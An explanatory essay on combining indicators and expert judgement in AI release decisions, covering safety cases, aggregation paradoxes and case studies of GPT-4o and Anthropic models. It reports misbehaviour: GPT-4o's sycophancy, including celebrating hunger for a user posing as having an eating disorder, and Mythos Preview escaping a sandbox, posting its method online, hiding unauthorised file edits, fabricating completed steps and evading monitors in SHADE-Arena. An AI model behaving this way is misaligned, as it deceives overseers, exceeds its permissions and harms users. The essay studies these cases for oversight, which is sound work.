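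Even a crude formula can do well. In 1979 Robyn Dawes described graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with teachers' ratings of the same students a few years later, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because it leaves out the applicants the committee rejected, but the gap is large.

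Dawes thought that people were good at choosing which facts matter but poor at combining facts of different kinds. A formula weighs the same evidence the same way every time, while a person may weigh it differently depending on mood, tiredness or the previous case. A release committee's main task is to combine findings of different kinds, and it may do this badly even when there is no good formula to use instead.

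### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore that prediction, because a broken leg is decisive but too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula.

Suppose that just before a release, an engineer discovers that a software fault has hidden half of the model's actions from the monitoring system. The monitoring scores are now almost worthless, but a weighted average would still give them full weight.

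Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions and do worse than the formula alone. Suppose a rule is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert reverses its answer in 10 of the 100. If the expert picks those 10 no better than chance, the reversals turn about 8 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right, so the number of correct answers falls from 80 to about 74. The expert breaks even only if the rule was wrong in 5 of the 10 cases, which is two and a half times its usual error rate.

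A developer can limit this damage by making it harder to override a block than to stop a release. Anyone on the committee could stop a release that the rule allows, but releasing a model that the rule blocks would require a formal waiver with new evidence. This will cause some needless delays, but it is sensible where a bad release would do much more harm than a delay.

### Do these findings apply to model releases?

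Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, wrote in 2009 that it becomes reliable only when the situation has regular patterns and the expert gets enough practice and feedback to learn them. Release decisions offer few regular patterns and little practice or feedback. If a developer withholds a model, nobody learns what it would have done, and if a released model helps an attacker, people may never trace the attack back to it. Even excellent researchers on a release committee have had little chance to learn which findings come before a disaster.

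The same lack of outcomes limits a formula, because nobody can work out the best weights from a handful of releases. Dawes's equal weights avoid this problem, but they require the developer to know whether a higher score is good or bad, which isn't always clear for AI. Baker and colleagues found that a monitor may detect less cheating only because the model has learned to hide it.

The older research also mostly measures average accuracy. A rule that makes the right decision on 99 models and releases one catastrophic model would still be 99% accurate. A simple average also treats each finding separately, although some findings are worse together. A model that often exceeds its authorised scope is far more dangerous if it can break into well-defended systems than if it can barely write code. A committee can notice such a combination the first time it appears, and the developer can then write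 it into a rule for later models.

The research therefore supports fixed rules most strongly for work that people do often and can check, such as grading transcripts or deciding which alerts need a reply within 30 minutes. Judgement is more useful for deciding whether a test still measures what it should, whether two findings make each other worse, and whether something important is missing. Developers need judgement most for new kinds of model, which they have the least practice judging.

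### Rating the parts before judging the whole

Structure can make judgement more reliable without replacing it with a formula. In 2019 Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a method called the mediating assessments protocol for large one-off decisions, such as whether one company should buy another. It is meant to stop people from forming an early impression and then reading all the later evidence in its light. A release committee could follow it like this:

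1. Before seeing the results, agree on a short list of assessments that together cover the decision.
2. Have people rate each one from its own evidence, without knowing the other ratings. Where possible, they should compare the model with earlier models and say where it ranks.
3. Go through the assessments one at a time in the meeting. Members write down their own ratings before the discussion and can change them afterwards.
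4. Discuss the release itself only when all the ratings are on the table. The group can then use its intuition, and its decision need not match the average.

The idea goes back to an interview that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which barely predicted how well the recruit would do. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving on to the next. Afterwards, they closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. The six scores together predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and so did the overall rating, so intuition was useful once the interviewers had scored the traits one by one.

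Research on hiring also supports the protocol, but only indirectly, because employers hire many people and can see how they perform. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that structured interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. There is no comparable evidence that the protocol improves decisions about company takeovers or AI releases. Still, it takes only some extra discipline in the meeting, and it leaves a record of what each person thought before hearing the others.

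For the hypothetical model, the cyber team would rate "cannot rule out the threshold" at 60 and the behaviour team would rate the fault on scope at 40, each before hearing the other's results, so that neither could adjust its rating to fit the other's. In the final discussion, the committee would see that the model might be able to break into other systems and also tends to do things nobody has authorised. Together, these findings are a much stronger reason for holding it back than one would infer from the average of 86.8. But separate ratings can't correct a weakness that both teams' tests share, such as being easy for the model to recognise as tests.

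### Safety cases

An overall judgement is hard to challenge if the only record of it is a sentence such as "the residual risk is low". A safety case sets out the reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Other industries, including aerospace and carmaking, adopted it later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

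A safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim that deploying a certain system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim rests on two smaller ones. The first is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

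This is an inability argument, which holds that the model can't cause the harm. A control argument accepts that the model could cause it but holds that safeguards will prevent it, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the model won't try. The hypothetical model's fault on scope would badly weaken a trustworthiness argument, but a control argument would still hold if the controls had been shown to stop unauthorised actions.

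*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters, which are doubts that could defeat part of an argument, for a worked case about a company called RobotCorp. One is that an AI might use strategies no human would, so comparing it with human experts understates the risk. Another is that two of the claims rest on the same indirect testing method, so a flaw in that method would weaken both. The main claim has a target of 1 in 10,000, but nobody has shown where this number comes from or how confident the company is of meeting it. Many of the listed doubts would be fatal to an argument that relied only on the AI being unable to cause harm, but they are less serious for RobotCorp because its case also relies on controls.

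Unlike a list of scores, an overall judgement that sets out its reasoning lets a reader see which doubts affect the conclusion and argue about a particular step.

### How sure can a safety case be?

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves. They used a fragment of the cyber case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If it were 95% confident in each part, its confidence in the conclusion would be only 70%, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts.

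The calculation assumes the parts can fail independently. A developer can do better by supporting the same claim with separate arguments. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. That advantage shrinks if both arguments depend on the same tests, which is why the shared method in the RobotCorp case matters.

It is also unclear where the percentages should come from. Barrett and colleagues experimented with a panel of language models in place of human experts. Others can repeat this procedure, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement could create false confidence. Barrett and colleagues concluded that credible numbers are very hard to produce but that trying to produce them still improves the argument, which seems right. An estimate of 80% for one step mainly helps the developer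 decide which step to work on next.

Published cases often omit even a rough estimate. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while deceiving their overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no analysis of how confident the company needed to be in each claim. Google DeepMind had itself listed important reasons the argument might fail, but maintained that it would hold in the near future. The reviewers had to assume the company considered the remaining risk acceptable.

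They recommend that a developer at least say which parts of its case are weakest. They also suggest that reviewers form their own view of the weak points and the residual risk before reading the developer's. In the mediating assessments protocol, people likewise write down their ratings before hearing anyone else's.

### Does a safety case invite confirmation bias?

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the best-known objection to safety cases, which is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She argued that engineers should instead try to show how the system could cause an accident. She also pointed out that most publications on safety cases described how to write one or gave the author's opinion, without data on whether safety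 cases worked.

One of her examples was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it, largely because the people who prepared the case assumed from the start that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so the document presented their assumption as a finding.

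The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a related criticism of safety cases for frontier models. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

Feakins and colleagues reply that these are faults of badly made safety cases, which safety engineers call "paper safety". In their view, a proper safety case starts when a system is being designed and continues until it is taken out of use, so it guides the search for evidence. They criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for starting when the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because of many design decisions, and its lack of failures in testing is only one part of the argument. They also object that one cyber template cites evidence for its claim of "no risk" from new kinds of attack without arguing why that evidence is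 enough.

Their reply describes good practice well, but it doesn't fully answer Leveson, because a team can keep a document up to date for years and still believe in it too readily. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to change the attitude of the people who write them, but Feakins and colleagues note that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Barrett and colleagues make a more practical proposal to appoint people inside and outside the company whose explicit task is to find flaws in the argument. This doesn't remove anyone's bias, but it gives those people a reason to look for evidence that the writers would rather not find.

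OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 require a member of another team to write a dissent report on each safety case for a training run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The writer looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

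The guidelines combine this judgement with fixed rules. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the training run stops automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that would block the run. Such rules suit training, where the same events happen many times and a pause of a few hours does little harm.

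OpenAI doubts it can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The September guidelines don't say how to argue that a model is ready for customers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure the measures would be enough but thought fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice.

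By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification. This closes a gap, because the Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation that might have seemed routine. But a large research company runs many such tasks, and people who approve similar forms all day may stop reading them, as some surgical teams did with their checklists. OpenAI could test for this by submitting a few deliberately faulty justifications and counting how many are approved.

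### Anthropic's judgement on automated AI research

Anthropic's assessments of whether its models can automate AI research show what happens when tests stop giving useful answers. AI that can do this could speed up its own development so much that other risks arrive before anyone is prepared for them. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had five sources of evidence for judging whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

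| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Hard subset of SWE-bench Verified | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average | Skill at well-defined software repairs |
| First internal research suite | At or near the maximum on most tasks | Little, because better models can't score much higher |
| Second internal research suite | 0.613; a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence | That this test can no longer rule it out |
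| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model met the threshold | What informed users believe |
| Trend in model improvement | Roughly steady for about a year | Whether progress is accelerating, though Anthropic had low confidence in it |

A strict "cannot rule out" rule based on the second suite would have treated Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold, but Anthropic judged that it had not. The 0.6 was itself the suite designer's opinion, and the suite consists of scaled-down research tasks, which are easier to specify and grade than a real project. The staff also said the model couldn't manage a vague task for a week, didn't know enough about the company to set priorities, and had trouble revising a plan when it learned something new. These are good reasons to think the score overstated what the model could do. METR's later assessment of the stronger Mythos 5.1 supports this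 conclusion.

However, the survey is weaker evidence than "none of 16" suggests. Anthropic asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. All 16 respondents could have answered no while still putting the chance at 40%, which is too high to rule the possibility out. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by asking each person for a probability. Some of the answers also reflected experience with earlier versions of the model, and the respondents were judging their own employer's model.

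The staff's estimates of their own productivity are harder still to interpret. They ranged from 30% to 700% more output with the model, with a median of 100%. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Tools have improved a lot since then, but the experiment is still a reason to distrust such estimates. Even if each person's output did double, the pace of research would not, because researchers also wait for computing power and for experiments to finish. If staff work takes up half of a project's time, doing that work twice as fast makes the project only a third faster.

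Anthropic has also described the threshold in several ways. The February test concerned an entry-level researcher. The same report also uses Anthropic's recommended standard for the whole industry, which is the ability to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams". By the time of Mythos 5.1, the threshold was a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI progress.

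There is a good argument for the change, because replacing one junior employee is not catastrophic and a measure of overall progress is closer to the danger that worries Anthropic. But the newer standards are harder for a model to meet, and Anthropic adopted them as its models were approaching the old one. A speed-up in progress can also be seen only after it has begun, so measuring it leaves less time to prepare than testing a model's ability would.

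Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 had not crossed the threshold because it fell short of very good human researchers. That doesn't show whether the model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond Claude Mythos Preview, so it relied on the earlier model's risk assessment instead of writing a new risk report.

Critics object that this reasoning works only if Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview in every respect that matters. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, one on evading DNA-synthesis screening and one on predicting the behaviour of RNA. Anthropic discounted both results. It also reworded its threshold for novel weapons, describing as a clarification a change that the critics said made the threshold harder to meet. The critics accept that none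 of this shows Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Anthropic may well have been right about all of these models. General capability is a reasonable guide to the risk from a new model, and fully reassessing each small release would take staff away from more important work. But every step in the argument rested on a judgement that favoured release: that the saturated tests no longer meant much, that the threshold needed different wording, and that two higher scores didn't matter. Anthropic could make later such judgements easier to trust by stating beforehand what would change its mind, such as a model completing a vague, week-long research project without help.

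## What should be done when the indicators and the overall assessment disagree?

A release committee's ratings of individual indicators can conflict with its judgement of the model as a whole. Sometimes every indicator passes but the committee still thinks the model is unsafe, and sometimes an indicator looks bad but the committee still wants to release the model. The mediating assessments protocol allows this, since the final decision need not match the ratings. The indicator or the judgement may be wrong, or both may be right about different things.

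### How every item can pass while the whole fails

Risks that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose a developer accepts any single risk below 1% and sets a limit of 2% for the whole model. If the model has ten independent residual risks, each with a 0.5% chance of causing severe harm within a year, every risk passes on its own, but the chance of at least one severe harm is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, more than twice the overall limit.

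The total depends on how the risks are connected. It ranges from 0.5%, if all ten harms always happened together, to 5%, if no two could happen in the same year. A developer rarely knows where in this range its model falls, but it can use the sum of the risks as an upper limit. To be sure of staying within 2%, it would have to keep each of the ten risks to 0.2%. Risk also accumulates across models, so a developer that makes eight independent releases a year, each with a 0.5% risk, runs a total risk of about 3.9%.

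The philosopher Henry Kyburg described a similar problem, the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that they all will. A committee makes the same mistake if it infers that the model is acceptable because it has judged each of ten risks acceptable.

Faults can also interact, as when a model that exceeds its authorised scope is also skilled at hacking, but a list has a row for each fault and usually none for the pair. Eleven items make 55 pairs, too many to test thoroughly. A developer can start with the pairs in which one fault would disable the safeguard against the other.

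Tests don't cover dangers that nobody has listed. A fault can also do more harm in a more capable model, even if it becomes rarer. Suppose an old model does something reckless in 1 in 10,000 tasks and its successor does so in only 1 in 30,000. If staff give the new model five times as many unsupervised tasks, and each mistake does four times as much damage, the expected harm is almost seven times as high, even though the indicator for recklessness shows a big improvement.

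### Reviewers who accept the items but reject the release

A committee can also reach contradictory conclusions even when each member's views are consistent. Suppose three reviewers agree that a model is ready only if its behaviour is acceptable and its safeguards hold.

| Reviewer | Is its behaviour acceptable? | Do its safeguards hold? | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
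| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee releases the model if it votes on the items and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces this puzzle to Kornhauser and Sager, who described three judges deciding whether somebody had broken a contract. Philip Pettit later generalised it as the "discursive dilemma". Mongin (2018) explains in *Judgment Aggregation* that it can affect an expert committee as easily as a court.

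In a more extreme case, five reviewers assess five items and each rejects a different one. Every item passes by four votes to one, yet all five reviewers think the model isn't ready.

Changing the voting rule won't remove the problem entirely. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that when the questions are connected in this way, the only rules that meet four modest conditions are those that always adopt the same person's opinion. The rule must work for any set of consistent opinions, give a complete and consistent answer, adopt any unanimous view, and settle each question using only the votes on that question.

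A committee therefore has to give up one of these conditions. It could always draw its conclusion from the votes on the items, but this would release the model that all five reviewers reject. A safer choice is to let the committee leave an item undecided, and pass it only when nobody has a serious unanswered objection. In the table, both items would then stay undecided until B and C had explained their doubts. One stubborn reviewer could hold up an item for a long time, so the committee needs a way to decide when an objection has been answered. Even a committee that prefers majority votes should vote on both the items and the conclusion, because a mismatch shows that its members object to the release for different reasons.

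### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a release in which the numbers looked good but some experts had doubts. The release was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran automated tests on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and safety tests that mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", and a small number of ordinary users then tried it.

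The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly name sycophancy (flattering people and agreeing with them too readily), and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but none of that work was yet part of the release checks.

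OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than a vague unease. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day.

The updated model encouraged impulsive actions, fuelled people's anger and reinforced their negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT provided. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

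By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tried to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past chats and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but in OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together seem to have weakened the main reward signal in training, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

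The user trial had the same weakness, because OpenAI judged the result partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used in training. A model that learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in both. The expert testers' unease was vague, but it was more valuable than it seemed because it came from a different kind of evidence.

OpenAI published a brief explanation on 29 April and the longer one on 2 May. In the first, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) criticised that explanation as "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage.

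In the second account, OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when user trials looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

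The testers' warning looks more convincing in hindsight than it could have at the time. OpenAI didn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If they have doubts about half of all updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence. A developer could find out by recording each tester's impression before every release and comparing it with what happens afterwards. Still, OpenAI could have spent a few days looking into the warning with little harm, since users already had a working model.

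### Why the best-behaved model was also the riskiest

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 contained a different kind of conflict. Anthropic described the model as the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any it had released.

| Measure | Result for Mythos Preview |
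|---|---|
| Success of simulated users trying to misuse the model | Less than half the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Behaviour related to deception | Less than half the rate for Opus 4.6 |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Lower than for any earlier Anthropic model tested |
| Following instructions, safety and four other qualities in coding work | Better than Opus 4.6 on all six |
| Continuing an act of sabotage that testers had written into its history | More than twice as likely as earlier models |
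| Business practices in a profit-making simulation | More aggressive than Opus 4.6, in an early version |
| Internal signs that it suspected a test | About 29% of transcripts from the main behaviour tests |

Anthropic explained the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous mountains, so the clients may be in greater danger overall. Likewise, a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, especially if it is very good at hacking. It often solves problems in ways that are hard for an ordinary user to follow. People also give it more freedom and check it less often because it usually does well.

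The worst evidence came from early versions that Anthropic's staff had already begun to use. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the project's history. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations for all users, despite a warning to be careful.

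Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all, including all the most severe, involved early versions of the model. Attempts to hide a forbidden action occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, and Anthropic found no clear case in the final version. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own.

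Anthropic had tried to catch such problems in advance. For the first time, it waited 24 hours before letting staff use a model as an agent, while specialists ran about a dozen kinds of assessment. They found no coherent misaligned goals, and staff got access on 24 February. The review found some early signs of trouble, such as the model claiming to have completed steps that it had made up. But the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring.

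Anthropic later identified several reasons. Its automated tester couldn't easily imitate the very long working sessions in which the problems arose. Finding rare faults requires reviewing many transcripts, and a small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of ordinary staff use. The one-day limit also encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures. A longer review would have helped with some of this, but reviewers couldn't fully see how the model behaved in staff use until most staff had access to it.

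To reach the overall rating in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic first asked whether the model was likely to attempt something seriously harmful, and then whether an attempt would get past the company's monitoring and security. It applied the answers to six routes to harm, such as sabotaging safety research or copying the model's weights to an outside computer. It concluded that the total risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

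Anthropic listed three or four reasons for reassurance for each route and rated each reason either "weak" or "moderate". Several moderate barriers can add up to a strong defence. If three independent barriers each stop 80% of attempts, only 0.8% get through. But the arguments for all six routes relied partly on the claim that the model was unlikely to try, which rested largely on the same alignment assessment. If that assessment missed something important, all six arguments would be weaker. Anthropic gave no figure for the total across the six routes, so outsiders can't check how it added them up.

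### The decision to release Mythos Preview to a few partners

Anthropic gave the model to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It judged that the benefits justified the risks from the model's behaviour, which it called seemingly manageable. It also urged the partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause damage that is hard to reverse.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public mainly because it was concerned that attackers would use it to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Alignment was a lesser concern. Its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it to limit the release, so the company's judgement was stricter than its rules. Thezvi contrasted the decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, an early language model, which was a general precaution. Anthropic had a specific danger in mind and evidence that the model could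 cause it.

In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued that policymakers should treat the model as a possible loss of control risk, not solely as a misuse problem. The incidents support this view. Limiting access to trusted partners keeps the model away from criminals, but it does little to stop the model from deleting a partner's work, although it reduces the number of places where that could happen.

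Others asked why Anthropic's February Risk Report hadn't covered the model, since staff started using it at about the time the report came out. Anthropic's optimism about the future also drew criticism. In the original risk update of 7 April, Anthropic said it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later it narrowed this to an achievable path to significant improvement on at least the kinds of failure it had found in Mythos Preview. The revised claim is easier to defend, because a company can't know how to fix faults it hasn't discovered.

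The mountain-guide argument seems sound. A model that rarely behaves badly can still pose a high total risk, because the total also depends on how people use the model and how much harm each mistake does. A developer therefore can't keep its risk level steady by keeping its models equally well behaved. Anthropic drew the same conclusion and said it would have to improve its safeguards faster as capabilities grew.

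### When a favourable judgement overrules a bad indicator

The same system card contains a conflict in the opposite direction. Anthropic judges whether AI is speeding up its research partly by how fast its models improve. Steady progress had been one reassuring sign for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview improved by more than the earlier trend predicted, which on its face was a bad sign.

Anthropic concluded that factors other than AI-accelerated research had caused the gains. It therefore judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, then defined as the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. It was less confident in this judgement than it had been for any earlier model. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the company's more objective tests, so the judgement depended heavily on trends, which Anthropic called "highly noisy", and on staff reports, which it called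 subjective.

Anthropic may have been right, because a model can improve suddenly when a company uses more computing power or researchers have a good idea. The trend is also a poor test of this threshold. It reflects research done before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up later research. For the same reason, a steady trend would not have shown that the model was below the threshold.

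Anthropic counted a steady trend as reassuring and then explained away a faster one. An indicator is not much use if it can support a release but never count against it. Anthropic could avoid this by stating in advance how large a jump would be a warning, and what evidence would show that AI hadn't caused it. If it had done so for Mythos Preview, its explanation could have been checked against that standard.

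Anthropic also discounted an increase in the model's ability to act in secret. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden task while a monitor watches, the success rate with long written reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. It considered this rate low in absolute terms and remained moderately confident in its monitoring.

That is a reasonable answer for a harm that takes many secret actions, because most attempts would fail and a failure could alert the staff. It is less convincing for a harm that needs only one success and can't be undone. A technical error in Anthropic's training of the model adds some doubt. In 8% of training episodes, the reward took the model's written reasoning into account, which could have taught the model to leave revealing thoughts out of that reasoning.

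Outside reviewers can help establish whether a conclusion holds even when some of the arguments for it are weak. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. It agreed that the risk was very low but disputed several of the supporting claims. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, and noted some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

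METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. That left the question open without showing that the risk was high. A developer in that position should look for better evidence before relying on the favourable answer.

### A procedure for resolving the conflict

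Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model has trained it to stay within its authorised scope, and has tested the safeguards for the capability threshold it couldn't rule out. All 11 items now score above the pass mark of 80, but two of the five release committee members still think the model isn't ready. The developer could work through the disagreement in five steps.

1. **Record the conflict.** Write down both verdicts, who holds them and why, before anyone changes either. People otherwise tend to revise whichever verdict is easier to revise. Here the record would state that all 11 items passed and that two members distrust the way the model asks users for permission.
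2. **Test the measurement.** Repeat the relevant tests on the exact version planned for release, using at least one method that played no part in training. Test the judgement as well. Staff who don't know which model is which could compare 40 pairs of answers from the old and new models and pick the worse one. If there were no real difference, they would choose the new model 28 or more times less than 1% of the time.
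3. **Look for missing items.** Ask the doubters to describe the worst thing that could plausibly happen, then find the item that should catch it. If there isn't one, write a quick test. Records of real use are especially helpful, since the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared there.
4. **Check accumulation.** Add up the residual risks, look for dangerous pairs of faults, and estimate how much more freedom people will give the new model than the old one.
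5. **Decide.** Set a date for the decision in advance and say which evidence settled it. If the question is still open on that date, the more cautious verdict should stand where the possible harm is severe or irreversible.

In this example, the staff judge the new model's answers worse in 31 of the 40 pairs. The reason is that the model now asks for permission before every risky action, but describes the action so vaguely that users agree to things they don't understand. The scope test counts these actions as authorised, so the model passes that item. The developer adds an item on whether users understand what they are approving, and the model fails it.

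The investigation could have turned out differently, and the response depends on what it finds.

| What the investigation finds | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The indicator measures the wrong thing | Replace the test and withdraw the old pass or fail |
| A danger has no item | Add the item and test it before release |
| Acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable total | Reduce the largest risks, even though each one passes |
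| The model behaves better but can do more damage | Limit its access or strengthen the controls around it |
| Nobody can reproduce the reviewers' concern | Let the items stand and keep a record of the concern |

The last result doesn't prove the reviewers were wrong. Staff comparing short answers would probably have missed the faults that Mythos Preview showed in long working sessions, so the comparison has to resemble the situation that caused the concern.

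### Should it be easier to say no than yes?

One proposal for the final step is to let decision-makers use their judgement freely to block a release that the indicators support, but require a written waiver to approve one that the indicators don't support. The closest public commitment by a developer is OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to block a release based on testers' impressions even when the measurements look good. That promise doesn't cover approving a release against the indicators.

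The rule would have changed the GPT-4o decision if any of the uneasy testers had been able to use it. It also fits Anthropic's choice to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, which its policy didn't require. The argument for the rule is that wrongly releasing a model can do far more harm than wrongly withholding one.

The drawback depends on how many people can block a release. Suppose five reviewers judge independently, and each objects to 5% of sound models and 40% of faulty ones.

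| Objections needed to stop a release | Sound models stopped | Faulty models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 92% |
| Two | 2% | 66% |

Now suppose that 100 models have passed all their tests and 10 of them are faulty. If one objection is enough to stop a release, the reviewers will stop about 9 faulty models and 20 sound ones. If the committee requires two, they will stop about 7 faulty models and 2 sound ones. The one-objection rule catches two or three more faulty models but holds back about 18 more sound ones. This is worthwhile only if releasing a faulty model does more than about seven times as much harm as delaying a sound one. A developer could compromise by investigating briefly after one objection and stopping the release after two.

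Product teams would object that they could lose months of work to a colleague's hunch. Some of the people waiting for the model would have a stronger objection, that blocking a model useful for defence is not always the safe choice. If a reviewer had blocked Mythos Preview completely, the partners who used it to find flaws in their software would have had to wait, and attackers might have found some of those flaws first.

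Psychologists who study expert judgement could also object, because experts who overrule a formula tend to make its predictions worse. The rule accepts more mistakes overall in return for fewer of the most harmful kind. That is defensible for a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, but harder to defend for a small update whose worst likely fault is an awkward tone. The developer might therefore reserve the rule for larger risks.

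A reviewer who can veto a release without giving reasons might also do so for bad ones, such as disliking the product, favouring a rival project or wanting to avoid blame. Requiring a full written argument at the start would deter this, but it would also have kept the GPT-4o testers from objecting, because they couldn't yet say what was wrong. The developer could let a veto take effect at once and lapse after two weeks unless the reviewer has helped turn the concern into something others can check. The committee could extend the veto if the danger is severe.

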